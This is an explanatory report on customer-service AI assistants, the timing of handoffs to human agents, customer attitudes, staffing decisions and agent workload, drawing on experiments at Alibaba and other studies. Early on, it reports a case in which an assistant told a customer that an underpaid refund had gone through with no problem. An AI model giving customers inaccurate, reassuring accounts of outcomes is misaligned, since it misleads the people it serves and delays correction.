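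An example in the paper suggests that checking for unresolved contradictions could bring in a human sooner. A customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The assistant replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem. After three exchanges a human agent took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. The customer's tone never rose above the second-lowest of five levels of negativity, so a detector that waited for strong anger would have missed this chat. A check for conflicting amounts could have caught it by the second exchange.

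### What human agents did after taking over

Human agents put somewhat less work into a chat after an emotional handoff. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handoff and 9.9 when they had stepped in without an alert. A language model also graded what the agents wrote, and it agreed with human graders on more than 90% of a sample. It rated agents as proactive, such as by explaining something without being asked, in 44% of chats after an emotional handoff and in 57% to 58% of the others. After emotional handoffs, agents also scored lower for seeking information and offering solutions, but about the same for empathy.

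The researchers suggest that agents were showing learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. The data can't confirm this because they don't show what the agents were thinking. By the seventh exchange, the assistant may already have asked the obvious questions, leaving the human agent fewer to ask.

One of the paper's measures is also misleading. Human agents handled 43% of all exchanges in chats with emotional handoffs, compared with 65% in chats with technical ones, and the paper treats the lower share as a sign of lower effort. But the human's share falls automatically when the assistant talks for longer before the handoff. The number of exchanges after the handoff was nearly the same, at 5.1 and 5.5.

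Pay may also have influenced the agents. Alibaba paid a quality bonus for ineligible chats, but paid for eligible ones by number alone. An agent who spent ten extra minutes helping a frustrated customer in an eligible chat earned nothing more and had less time for the chats that carried a bonus. The same rule applied after technical handoffs, so it can't explain the whole difference, but it gave agents little reason to persist with the hardest cases. A company that wants its agents to rescue failed chats could start by paying a quality bonus for those chats too.

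### How strong is the evidence on timing?

Alibaba randomised which agents had the assistant, so the experiment gives good evidence that the assistant shortened eligible chats and lowered their ratings. The experiment did not randomise the reason for a handoff or its timing, so conclusions about those depend on the matching.

The matching made each pair of chats alike at the start, but an emotional handoff happens only if the customer becomes frustrated later, and the matched human-only chat may have gone smoothly. Some of the 0.928-point difference would therefore appear even if human agents frustrated customers just as often as the assistant did. A fairer comparison would use human-only chats in which the customer became equally frustrated at the same point.

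This bias runs in the opposite direction for chats without a handoff. Neither algorithm raised an alarm in these chats and no agent saw a reason to step in, so they should have received better ratings than their matches. Instead, their ratings were 0.858 points lower. The evidence that customers disliked talking to this assistant is therefore stronger than the evidence that late handoffs did harm.

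Another bias arises when agents decide for themselves which chats to take over, because they may choose the ones they think they can save. That would make stepping in early look more effective than it is.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Emotional handoffs lowered ratings by 0.40 points more than agents' own takeovers did, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.26, so the two effects may not differ. The two estimates use only 446 and 418 ratings, including ratings of the matched chats. Customers rated 23% of the chats in the emotional comparison but only 15% to 17% in the others, perhaps because angry people are more likely to leave a rating.

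The difference in repeat contacts is harder to dismiss. It is 9.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.8, and it doesn't depend on who answered a survey.

Technical handoffs and agents' own takeovers both came early, but only the takeovers lowered ratings, so timing can't explain everything. The researchers read some of the chats that agents had taken over and found that they had stepped in for both technical and emotional reasons. Some of the customers were probably already annoyed, so the state of the conversation seems to matter as well as the number of exchanges.

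Even if timing explained the whole difference between the two groups, Alibaba would gain only a little on average from acting sooner. If every emotional handoff had gone as well as the agents' own takeovers, the average rating of supervised chats would have risen by 0.086 × 0.40, or about 0.03 points, and repeat contacts would have fallen by 0.8 percentage points. About one customer in twelve would benefit, but a more sensitive alarm would also interrupt some chats that were going to end well.

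Alibaba could test timing directly by setting the frustration alarm to go off at the first mild sign of annoyance, then choosing at random whether to alert the human agent immediately or two messages later. Because the two groups of customers would be alike when the alarm went off, any later difference would come from the delay.

### Better service on the other chats

Agents who supervised the assistant also did slightly better on the ineligible chats, which they still handled alone. Those chats were 1.8% shorter, and their ratings were 0.091 points higher. The agents switched away from each chat less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during it, out of an average of 213 seconds. This comparison is randomised, so the assistant probably caused the improvement. The quality bonus may have helped by encouraging agents to spend their spare attention on these chats.

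The small gain on ineligible chats roughly offset the large loss on eligible ones, because 94% of chats were ineligible. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2%, and there was no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

This balance depends on the assistant handling only a small share of chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the overall effect on ratings would become negative once the assistant handled more than about 18% of chats. That figure is rough, because the gain on other chats might grow as agents had more time for them. Still, a company can't assume that a trial with 6% of its chats would have the same results at 60%.

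Alibaba could instead have some agents only supervise. They might notice frustration sooner, because they wouldn't be writing to other customers at the same time. But they might gradually forget how to solve ordinary problems, and they would spend much of the day with customers the assistant had failed to help. The researchers don't recommend either arrangement for every company. Their experiment included only the mixed role, so the advantages of specialised supervisors are untested.

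The assistant dates from May 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current model would probably need technical help in far fewer than 44% of chats, and customers might find it more pleasant to talk to. But the *AGENTABSTAIN* results suggest that it may not be much better at stopping in time. The study also lasted only 17 days. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended, which left no comparison group for studying longer-term effects.

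### Other evidence on timing

A trial at a vaccination clinic in the Chinese city of Ningbo shows how a company can mistake a later handoff for a better one. Between January and May 2024, Zhou, Xu and colleagues tried four scripts for an automated telephone assistant (*Effectiveness of conversational script optimization by intelligent consultation robots on daily work*, 2025). The second and third scripts told callers how to ask for a human. The fourth left out these instructions and transferred callers only if they asked or if the assistant couldn't understand them.

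The share of callers who went straight to a human fell from 30% in the first week of the trial to 11% in the last. By then the assistant was handling 35% of calls by itself. More than half of the calls fell into neither category. Some of those callers may have reached a human later, and others may have hung up. Zhou and colleagues warn of "silent dropouts", people who give up before the assistant offers them a human. The clinic kept no recordings of what happened after a transfer, and only seven callers in the last phase gave an opinion, all of them positive. The team also tried the scripts one after another, so a change in what people were calling about could have affected the results.

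The speed of the human agent's replies after a handoff can matter too. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied a company that gave its human agents AI-written reply suggestions, starting on different dates for different agents. The experiment involved 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. With the suggestions, agents replied 22% faster and customers were generally happier. But if a chatbot had already failed to help, customers who received very fast replies suspected they were still talking to a bot. In those chats, slower replies improved customers' mood.

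The data run from December 2020 to November 2021, when few customers had come across AI that writes fluently, so people's suspicions may be different now. The company varied which agents had the suggestions, but didn't randomise how long agents waited before replying. These results don't justify keeping customers waiting on purpose. An agent who gives a name and mentions a detail from the earlier conversation may remove the same suspicion without a delay.

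A company can also avoid the handoff by keeping a human agent in the conversation from the start. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes how Taobao tried this a few months before the supervision experiment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI only suggested replies in that earlier test. When the researchers divided the agents into five groups, repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points in one group and didn't change clearly in the other four. Keeping a human in charge throughout therefore doesn't guarantee better service, and it saves less of the agents' time.

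Customers' reactions may also depend on when they learn that a human is available. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, a release from Queensland University of Technology, describes research by Huang and Dootson in which telling customers about this only after a chatbot had failed made them more likely to become aggressive. Customers who felt highly involved in the service, however, were more aggressive when they heard about the human early. Dootson suggests that they may have wondered why the company hadn't given them a human from the beginning. For most customers, an early mention seems better, and it costs a company much less than an early handoff.

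### Companies that changed course

Some companies have cut human agents because of AI and later hired people again. Bussewitz (2026) reports for the Associated Press that how often this happens "is hard to know". In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, though it attributes most of the recent cuts partly to the wider economy. Large cuts are less common than headlines suggest. In a survey of 321 service leaders that Gartner (2026) published in April, 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI, while 85% were giving human agents wider responsibilities.

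The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. In 2024 it announced that its assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. The next year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna would invest in human support (Fortune, 2025). Many news stories treated this as a retreat from AI.

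Siemiatkowski disputed that account, and OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him saying the assistant's work was growing. By November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, according to Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). He has since said that nobody at Klarna lost a job and that the company reduced its outsourcing instead, as CX Foundation (2026) reports. Klarna now plans to have the assistant answer easy questions and to offer human help as a "VIP experience", a phrase Siemiatkowski used on a podcast that CX Dive covered.

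Klarna thus added human agents while giving more work to its assistant. Siemiatkowski spoke about cost, quality and staffing, but said little about when a conversation should reach a human. His remarks support keeping enough people available, but offering human help as a privilege could mean that ordinary customers get it late.

The record is clearer at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, because the bank admitted a mistake. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an assistant for phone calls. The bank had told the union that the assistant was reducing calls to human agents, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. Employees disagreed, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes rising call numbers, offers of overtime, and team leaders answering the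 phones.

The bank withdrew the cuts after weeks of pressure and a dispute before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. It let the 45 employees stay or leave with a payout, and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call their jobs unnecessary.

Quartz (2026) goes further and reports that the assistant caused a surge in calls. The bank's statement that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" doesn't establish this, and calls may have risen for other reasons. Either way, the bank misjudged how many human agents it still needed. When there are too few agents, a customer can wait a long time even if the assistant starts the handoff early. Taobao's experiment didn't measure that delay, because a human agent was already assigned to every chat.

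## What do customers want, and what frustrates them?

Taobao's customers gave its assistant poor ratings even when it solved their problems about as often as a human would have. Elsewhere, customers often complain that the assistant answers quickly but doesn't solve the problem.

### Fast access and failed requests

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people, in two rounds, to describe a recent contact with a company's chatbot or human agents.

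| | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Got the request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The answers rely on memory, and people may remember failures best. The two groups may also have had different problems. At a large North American retailer, customers rarely took shipping or payment questions to the chatbot, according to a researcher's account in Stuff (2025) of more than half a million service conversations.

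The survey dates from April 2025 or earlier, so it mostly reflects older chatbots. Newer figures come from single companies and measure different things. For example, Taobao's assistant finished 35% of chats without a human in 2024, while experts rated 84% of sessions successful at Shopify, where merchants ask about their own business rather than dispute payments.

### Why people avoid a two-stage service

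Many people prefer to wait for a human even when a chatbot would save time on average. Kagan and colleagues ran paid online experiments to find out why.

Participants chose between two simulated services. In the basic version, the human service took 40 seconds, 20 in a queue and 20 with the agent. The chatbot started immediately and took 20 seconds. If it failed, the participant spent another 20 seconds in a queue and 20 with a human. With a chance *p* that the chatbot succeeds, its expected time is

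20 + (1 − *p*) × 40 seconds.

The two services take equally long when *p* is 0.5. At 0.75 the chatbot takes 30 seconds on average, 10 less than the human.

Each participant made 33 such choices, in sets of 11. The researchers picked three of these choices at random and made the participant sit through the waits before collecting a fixed payment, so a slow choice could mean a longer wait. Someone who cared only about average time would pick the chatbot in 5.5 of every 11 choices, counting a tie as half.

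The first experiment had 597 participants, after checks for comprehension and consistency, and compared three versions of the choice:

- **No labels and no uncertainty.** The two-stage service always had both stages, but the researchers shortened them to keep the average time the same. Participants chose it 4.47 times out of 11, and 4.32 times when all the waits were twice as long. The only thing left to dislike was the transfer.
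- **No labels, but an uncertain wait.** The second stage now happened only if the first one failed. Participants chose the two-stage service significantly less often, which shows a dislike of uncertain waits.
- **Labels added.** Participants now knew that one service was a chatbot and the other a live agent. This made no clear difference when waits were short. When they were long, it reduced use of the chatbot by up to about 10 percentage points.

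Most of the reluctance therefore came from the two-stage process, an effect Kagan and colleagues call gatekeeper aversion. When the chatbot would have saved time, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than time savings alone would predict.

Two smaller tests support this reading. When a chatbot and a human agent offered the same 40-second service, 56 of 113 people chose the human. When both were equally unreliable as a first stage, 49 of 100 did. People didn't mind the chatbot itself, but they minded it more when they risked being passed on.

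These tests probably understate the dislike of algorithms, because the "live agent" was only a set of prompts on a screen. In a later experiment, research assistants played the agent in a real chat, and chatbot use fell by 7 points.

The experiments also greatly simplify customer service. Participants had no real problem to solve, the human never failed, and participants knew the chatbot's exact chance of success. The waits were also very short. Doubling them lowered use of the two-stage service by 4.4 points, so people may be more reluctant to use it when a wait lasts ten minutes.

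For the shoe shop, suppose a customer can wait 9.3 minutes for a human agent who needs 8 minutes, or first spend 3 minutes with an assistant that succeeds half the time. Going straight to the human takes 17.3 minutes. Starting with the assistant takes 3 + 0.5 × 17.3, or about 11.7 minutes on average, but the half of customers it fails to help will need 20.3. A customer with a train to catch in 18 minutes would be right to choose the human, so disliking uncertainty isn't necessarily a mistake.

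### What makes people readier to try the assistant

Kagan and colleagues tested two inexpensive remedies on 427 more people. The first, displaying the average total time for each service, raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 points when waits were long but made no clear difference when they were short. The second was to have the chatbot tell users when it couldn't solve a request, instead of always offering a solution, right or wrong. This raised use by 5 to 10 points, but only when waits were short.

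A third remedy is a shorter queue for people whom the chatbot has failed. To estimate its value, the researchers fitted a model to participants' choices. In slightly simplified notation, the burden of choosing the chatbot is

*b* × *t*₁ + (1 − *p*) × (*n* + *β* × (*l* × *t*₂ + *a* × *t*₃)).

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the times spent with the chatbot, in the queue and with the human, and *b*, *l* and *a* are the burdens per second of each. *n* is the annoyance caused by a chatbot that hides its failure, and *β* is the factor by which a failure increases the felt burden of a delay. If *β* were 1.5, a ten-minute wait after a failed chatbot would feel like fifteen minutes.

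The researchers then calculated how many human agents a company would need if customers chose according to this model. Making the wait after a chatbot failure 10% shorter than other customers' wait cut staffing costs by at most 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. Combining all three remedies cut them by up to 19.7%.

That last figure is the highest estimate, and it applies to a chatbot that solves half of its requests in a moderately busy service that previously had none of the remedies. People go straight to a human when queues are very short, whatever the company does, and they already accept the chatbot when queues are very long. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the published version, omits the estimate from its abstract and instead warns there that companies that ignore these aversions will misjudge their staffing and investment in technology.

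The priority queue also makes people who ask for a human immediately wait longer. A company that uses it should keep the difference in waiting time small, or it will penalise customers who had good reason to skip the assistant.

### Telling customers that a human is there

Customers can't rely on being able to reach a human if they don't know the option exists. Huang and Dootson linked aggression to customers learning late that a human was available. According to QUT, the delay led people to deal with their feelings instead of the problem. However, participants were responding to a described scenario, so the evidence shows only how they expect to react.

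In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested disclosure in a study of 8,966 customers who contacted a telecommunications company during two weeks in February 2019. Most of the chats involved a human behind the scenes. The company's chatbot, Lisa, answered by itself only when it identified the customer's request with more than 95% confidence. Otherwise, an employee approved Lisa's suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one, all in the same chat window.

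The researchers randomly varied what customers learned about these employees. Some read at the start that a human colleague would answer if Lisa couldn't. Some received a similar notice only when an employee stepped in. Others received both notices or neither.

| When customers learned about the human | Words per customer message | Human replies per chat | Human time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
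| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
| Both times | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that disclosure raised the cost of the human work by 38% to 70%. They think the cost rose because people write longer, more natural messages when a human might read them, and Lisa understood such messages less well. In a follow-up experiment with 288 people, those who knew about the human cared more about making a good impression, which partly explained the change in style.

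The averages support this explanation better for the early notice than for the late one. The late notice alone raised the number of human replies by more than a third, while the average message grew by only a tenth of a word. Some customers may have had more to ask once they knew somebody was listening.

Much of the extra difficulty may have disappeared since 2019. Lisa matched messages to a fixed list of purposes, so it could handle "wrong bill" more easily than a polite paragraph. Current language models handle full sentences well.

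The field experiment also gives little evidence that early disclosure calms customers. Those who received the early notice wrote slightly more negatively, and the company resolved their problems just as completely. But the researchers measured the tone of whole chats and didn't look specifically at aggression after a failure.

Even if disclosing human involvement has drawbacks, concealing it can damage trust in ways that a two-week test can't measure. Most participants in the follow-up said they would want to know if a human was involved, and some said they would feel fooled and lose trust if they found out later.

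### What makes the transfer itself better or worse

Having to start again often frustrates customers. In the 23 interviews behind *When chatbots fail*, people complained about chatbots' poor integration with human agents, as well as their prying questions, fake human manner, and inability to understand or to solve complicated problems. They described anger and betrayal, and sometimes a passive sense of defeat.

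Dada, Hathaway and Kagan surveyed 202 people about transfers for *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*. About 90% had experienced a cold transfer and 69% a warm one. Average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 for warm transfers and 2.53 for cold ones. 72% preferred a warm transfer, even though the researchers warned them that it might mean a longer wait.

The question didn't specify how much more time, and people willing to spend two extra minutes may not be willing to spend ten. People may also have pictured one employee explaining the case to the next. An assistant's written note serves the same purpose only if the human agent reads it and makes that clear to the customer. The agent could open with "I can see two payments of 60 dollars, and one is still pending," so the customer knows she doesn't have to repeat herself.

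Zhang and Narayandas found that when human agents replied very fast after a chatbot's failure, customers suspected the replies were automated. Agents may already be adapting to this suspicion. The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* report that agents were 1.8 percentage points less likely to use AI-written suggestions word for word after the chatbot had failed to understand the customer. They may have lost confidence in the AI, or they may have wanted to sound less like it. One proposed remedy is to slow the suggestions down. Another is to tell customers that a human is answering and that AI only suggests wording, which is more honest and doesn't make them wait.

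When customers complained repeatedly about the same fault, AI suggestions made agents faster but barely improved customers' mood, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. In one case, the company kept sending a customer the wrong delivery because of problems at a new warehouse. When the agent offered credits, the customer replied that this was "not a solution". A handoff can't satisfy a customer if the human agent has no power to fix the cause.

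A waiting customer should at least know how long the wait will be. In Kagan and colleagues' experiment, the displayed times affected which service people chose, so it is only indirect evidence about customers who are already in a queue. But people's dislike of uncertain waits suggests that an honest estimate would help there too. If 20 people are ahead of her and the shop says "about 17 minutes", she can decide whether to wait or take a callback. If the shop said five minutes instead, she would stay in the queue and then get angry.

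### What customers say and what they do

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI in customer service offer a way to reach a human. Half said that generative AI made their interactions easier. For people unwilling to use it, the option to switch to a human if needed was most likely to change their minds.

People may overstate in a survey how much they want something when they give up nothing by asking for it. The same survey shows a similar gap for chatbots. In results published in September, Gartner (2026) found that 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service contact. Part of this gap must come from companies that offered no chatbot. Past experience probably explains some of the rest, since only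 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

Customers who rarely ask for a human may be content, or they may not know what to ask for, so a low request rate doesn't necessarily contradict the 87%. In the German experiment, 96.7% of chats contained no request for a human, but hidden employees stepped in during 61% of the chats, so many customers received human help without asking. Customers who knew about the employees from the start asked more often. Similarly, fewer callers to the vaccination clinic in Ningbo went straight to a human after the clinic stopped telling them how.

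The two kinds of evidence are compatible if customers value a human agent as insurance. Most people with fire insurance never make a claim but would still object to losing it. In Kagan and colleagues' paid choices, participants gave up time to avoid the risk of a longer wait, which is consistent with this explanation. Few requests for a human therefore don't show that a company can remove the option.

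### Should a company honour every request at once?

Leaving aside any legal right to a human, there are good arguments on both sides.

A request is evidence about the assistant as well as an expression of preference. Suppose the shop's assistant would handle 90% of billing conversations correctly. Customers ask for a human in 5% of those conversations and in 10% of the ones it would get wrong. Once a customer asks, the chance that the assistant would get her case right is

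0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.82.

That is below the shop's threshold of 0.85, so the assistant should hand over, even though it was above the threshold before the customer asked. She may know that her case is unusual, or have noticed a mistake that the assistant missed.

Refusing a customer's request for a human also does damage. Gartner advises against making AI a compulsory first step for every issue, because customers who have to make several failed attempts are less likely to use the tool again. A company can't easily make an honest promise that a human is available if its assistant can refuse a clear request for one.

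The main argument against handing over whenever a customer asks is that human agents' time is limited. At 70 handoffs an hour, one more adds 175 minutes to customers' total waiting time. A customer who asks for a human to track a parcel may delay someone whose card a thief is using. Even if the shop counts only the customer's own wait, at that rate it should hand over only when the assistant's chance of success is below 0.77, so a request that lowers the chance to 0.82 isn't enough by itself. Adding $3 for the goodwill lost by refusing would make handing over slightly cheaper, at $13.63 compared with $13.91 for carrying on.

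Some requests for a human also reflect a bad experience with another company's chatbot. A customer who types "agent" as her first message can't yet know how good this assistant is. The assistant could save her the wait, or at least get her to the right team, by asking a short question about her order.

Refusals are the hardest case for a bot. *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go*, an article from the consulting firm Bain, argues that people accept a refusal less readily from a bot than from a human, even if the outcome is the same. A customer who wants a fee reversed may argue with an employee and then a supervisor, but will eventually move on. If a bot refuses her, she feels she has to reach a human, even if only to argue.

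This claim is plausible, but Bain doesn't test it directly. Its loyalty scores for American banks and telecommunications companies are about 40 to 50 for simple digital tasks and sometimes below zero for complex ones. Those scores cover websites and apps as well as bots, and complex problems go wrong more often whoever handles them. *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* reports an experiment with simulated service failures in which human agents did more to soften people's negative judgements. The experiment comes closer to testing the claim, but it studied failures rather than correct refusals.

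A better test would give customers the same refusal and vary only whether it came from AI or a human. *When customers know it's AI* used this design for replies to food delivery problems, and participants considered AI competent in routine cases. That result may not apply to a customer who has just lost an argument about money.

If Bain is right, a company could still argue for or against having a human review the assistant's refusals. Customers should learn to accept those refusals only if they are usually correct, and a company needs human review to find out whether they are. A company might say that a second refusal from a human wastes everyone's time, and that customers will learn to accept the first. Bain expects them to adjust eventually, perhaps over many years. At 6 dollars for a review and 60 for a mistake, reviews pay for themselves if they correct at least one refusal in ten, before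 counting any delay to others. If fewer refusals are wrong, the case for review rests on fairness and goodwill.

Much of the disagreement disappears once "at once" is clearly defined. A company can always start the handoff immediately, even though it can rarely provide a human that quickly. In Oshrat and colleagues' design, the customer keeps her place in the queue while the assistant tries to help. A shop could do the same when a customer asks for a human. The assistant would confirm that she is in the queue, give the expected wait, offer a callback, and ask whether she would like it to look into the payment in the meantime. She would keep her place even if she ignored the question.

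Offering the assistant's help to customers while they wait doesn't remove the burden on a crowded queue, but some will leave the queue because the assistant has solved their problem. The shop could measure how many by randomly choosing which waiting customers receive the offer, then comparing how often each group leaves the queue and how often each contacts the shop again.

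## What do handoffs do to the people who receive them?

When an assistant solves a customer's problem, human agents have one fewer conversation to handle. But assistants mostly take the short conversations, so the agents' work shrinks by a smaller percentage than the number of customers they talk to.

### Fewer conversations, but longer ones

Suppose 70 of every 100 chats at the shop are simple and take a human agent 4 minutes each, and the other 30 are hard and take 12 minutes each. An assistant then takes over 60 of the simple chats.

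| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chats for human agents | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes of work | 640 | 400 |
| Average minutes per chat | 6.4 | 10 |
| Hard chats, as a share of chats | 30% | 75% |
| Hard chats, as a share of working time | 56% | 90% |

The agents have 60% fewer chats but only 37.5% less work. If the shop had ten agents who were busy 80% of the time, it had work for eight people and now has work for five. A manager who cut the team by 60% would keep four, so the queue would grow without limit.

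The average chat also becomes 56% longer, although nobody is working more slowly. If the shop kept its 6.4-minute target, agents would miss it in three out of four chats.

Time targets already strained workers before assistants became capable. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers at BT and Teleperformance in the United Kingdom and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. One BT worker recalled an older colleague who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the work. He took too long by the company's measures, and managers eventually pushed him out. His way of working may be the right one for the chats that an assistant hands to a human.

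### Harder cases and angrier customers

Customers with hard cases are often angry. A customer whose refund has failed three times has a complicated problem and good reason to be annoyed, so a slow chat could be due to the problem or the annoyance.

*Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* (Altman, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2021) compared messages within the same chat, so that the agent, the customer and the case stayed the same. Altman's thesis, *Emotional Load in Service Systems* (2021), gives the details. Software scored the emotion in customers' messages in 141,654 chats. When a message was one point more positive, the agent replied about 21% faster, or 14 seconds sooner. Agents also wrote 4% more in reply to a negative message than to a neutral one, but the extra length explains only a little of the delay.

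Chats that began one point more negative needed 1.7 more turns, an increase of 17%. This result is less certain because it compares different chats and adjusts only roughly for how hard each case was. Altman combines reply times and turns to estimate that an angry customer takes 15.7 minutes, a neutral one 11.1 and a happy one 7.6.

Slow replies make customers angrier in turn. A reply can also be slow because the agent is working hard on the problem, so Altman used only the delays caused by how busy the agent was. Doubling the reply time lowered the emotion score of the customer's next message by 0.43 points, about half a standard deviation. Without adjustments for the length of the replies and of the chat, the drop was only 0.06 points.

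Even the larger estimate implies that the loop between angry messages and slow replies fades. A message that is one point angrier slows the reply by about a quarter, which makes the next message 0.1 to 0.15 points angrier. If the anger lasts, something else must be sustaining it, such as a refund that still hasn't arrived.

Comparing messages within a chat doesn't fully control for how difficult the problem is. A customer may get angry when the agent tells her that the payment company has rejected the refund, which is also when the agent has to look for another solution. And because these agents served several customers at once, some may have put off answering the angry one. *Cognitive and Emotional Load Influence Response Time of Service Agents* (Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov, 2019), an earlier analysis of 145,995 chats, found that agents slowed down both when customers gave them more information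 to process and when customers were more emotional. Both therefore seem to add to an agent's load.

The mix of cases affects the shop's workload in minutes much more than anger does. At Taobao, about 13% of the chats that a human took over were emotional handoffs. If 5 of the shop's 40 remaining customers were angry and each took 41% longer, the work would rise from 400 minutes to about 421. If half of them were angry, it would rise to 482 minutes, still a quarter below the original 640.

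A small rise in customer anger can leave a tightly staffed centre short of agents. Altman calculates that the centre would need 4.4% more agents if 10% of messages turned from neutral to negative. In a simulation without the extra agents, customers waited two minutes longer.

### Several customers at once

Human chat agents usually serve more than one customer at a time, with an average of 2.3 in Altman's data. *When More Is Less* (Goes, Ilk and colleagues, 2018) studied chat logs and customer surveys from a large American service firm. Agents who handled more chats at once took longer to reply and solved fewer problems, and both lowered customer satisfaction.

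An assistant can make this worse even if the limit on simultaneous chats stays the same. Hard chats stay open longer, so they made up 56% of the shop's open chats before the shop introduced the assistant and 90% afterwards. If chats reach agents at random, the probability that an agent with three open chats has three hard ones rises from 18% to 73%. An agent could previously use the pauses in a hard chat to answer a question about sizes, but now the other two customers probably also need a careful search through payment records.

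The shop may therefore need to lower its limit from three chats to two. Customers would wait longer for a chat to begin, but the agent would then answer them faster. Altman found that agents with more simultaneous chats replied more slowly and wrote shorter messages, so the third chat adds less capacity than it appears to.

### What workers report

Evidence about the strain on workers comes mainly from surveys and interviews. Lee (2026), in the Labor Today article *S. Korea*, describes a survey of 168 call centre workers that the Federation of Korean Trade Unions conducted in autumn 2025. Workers reported an average of 8.55 complaints a day before their centres introduced AI and 10.08 afterwards, a rise of 18%. About 61% said their conditions had got worse.

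The survey is small, and a union ran it. Other changes at the centres could also have increased complaints. But 63% of the workers had received complaints about the AI systems themselves, which links at least part of the burden to AI. The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) reports that human agents now also get calls from AI assistants.

In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centre work at McMaster University in Canada, sees both kinds of load increasing. He said AI handles the simple calls and leaves workers with complicated ones from angry customers. He also said many workers are on medication and more are taking stress leave, though he gave no figures. *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout* (Pasto, 2026), a column by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly describes human agents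 stuck in a permanent "escalation" role.

The same technology also lets managers watch agents more closely. In a union statement to the US Senate, Salaam reports that most of the nearly 3,000 call centre workers in a survey had AI tools at work for tasks such as scheduling, training and evaluation. Some tools score an agent's tone of voice and speaking pace during the call. According to O'Brady, managers who want to dismiss someone can now search AI transcripts for every mistake that person has made. An agent who takes only hard cases will make more mistakes than one with a mixture, so a fair comparison has to account for how hard each agent's cases are.

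In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) used interviews and a survey of 1,894 American workers. They conclude that unions can reduce emotional exhaustion by getting companies to monitor workers fairly and use the results to help them improve.

There is less evidence on whether handoffs make people quit. O'Brady warns that stress from AI can increase turnover and absence, which is plausible. A company could test this by comparing resignations between teams that receive different shares of hard cases, provided that it didn't assign people to those teams by experience.

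### Does AI help for human agents lighten the load?

Companies also give human agents AI tools that suggest a diagnosis or a reply. *Generative AI in Action* reports that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found such a tool helped technical support workers solve more problems per hour, with larger gains for the less skilled. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little on average.

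AI suggestions saved human agents at Alibaba little time. For four weeks in early 2024, the company randomly gave suggestions to about half of 5,940 agents, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. Agents with the suggestions identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points, and customers came back within three days as often as before.

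A 1.1% saving on the shop's 400 minutes of work is about four minutes. Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and the researchers estimate that using them in every chat would save 4.1%, or 16 minutes, which is still much less than the time hard cases take. The suggestions also gave agents no new authority, so they couldn't help when a customer's problem needed an exception to the rules.

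The effects differed widely between agents. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, access to the suggestions shortened chats by 5.7% and raised ratings by 0.81 points. Among the fifth with the highest, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back. The researchers think the suggestions disrupted these agents' routines. The agents spent more time away in other chats, often starting on a new customer's problem, and replied more slowly later in a chat.

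The 9.0% slowdown is the estimated difference between using the suggestions in every chat and never using them. The top-rated agents used them in 18% of chats, so their replies slowed by about 1.6% overall. At that level of use, the rise in repeat contacts within ten minutes is about 0.6 percentage points instead of 3.5.

The estimated effects on ratings may also be too large. After an unusually good or bad month, agents' ratings tend to move back toward their usual level without any help. Among the lowest-rated agents who had the suggestions, the average rating rose 0.80 points, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect is just as large, which would mean that similar agents without the suggestions did not improve at all. That would be surprising, and it suggests that the estimate includes some of the ordinary recovery. The same problem could exaggerate the harm to the top-rated agents.

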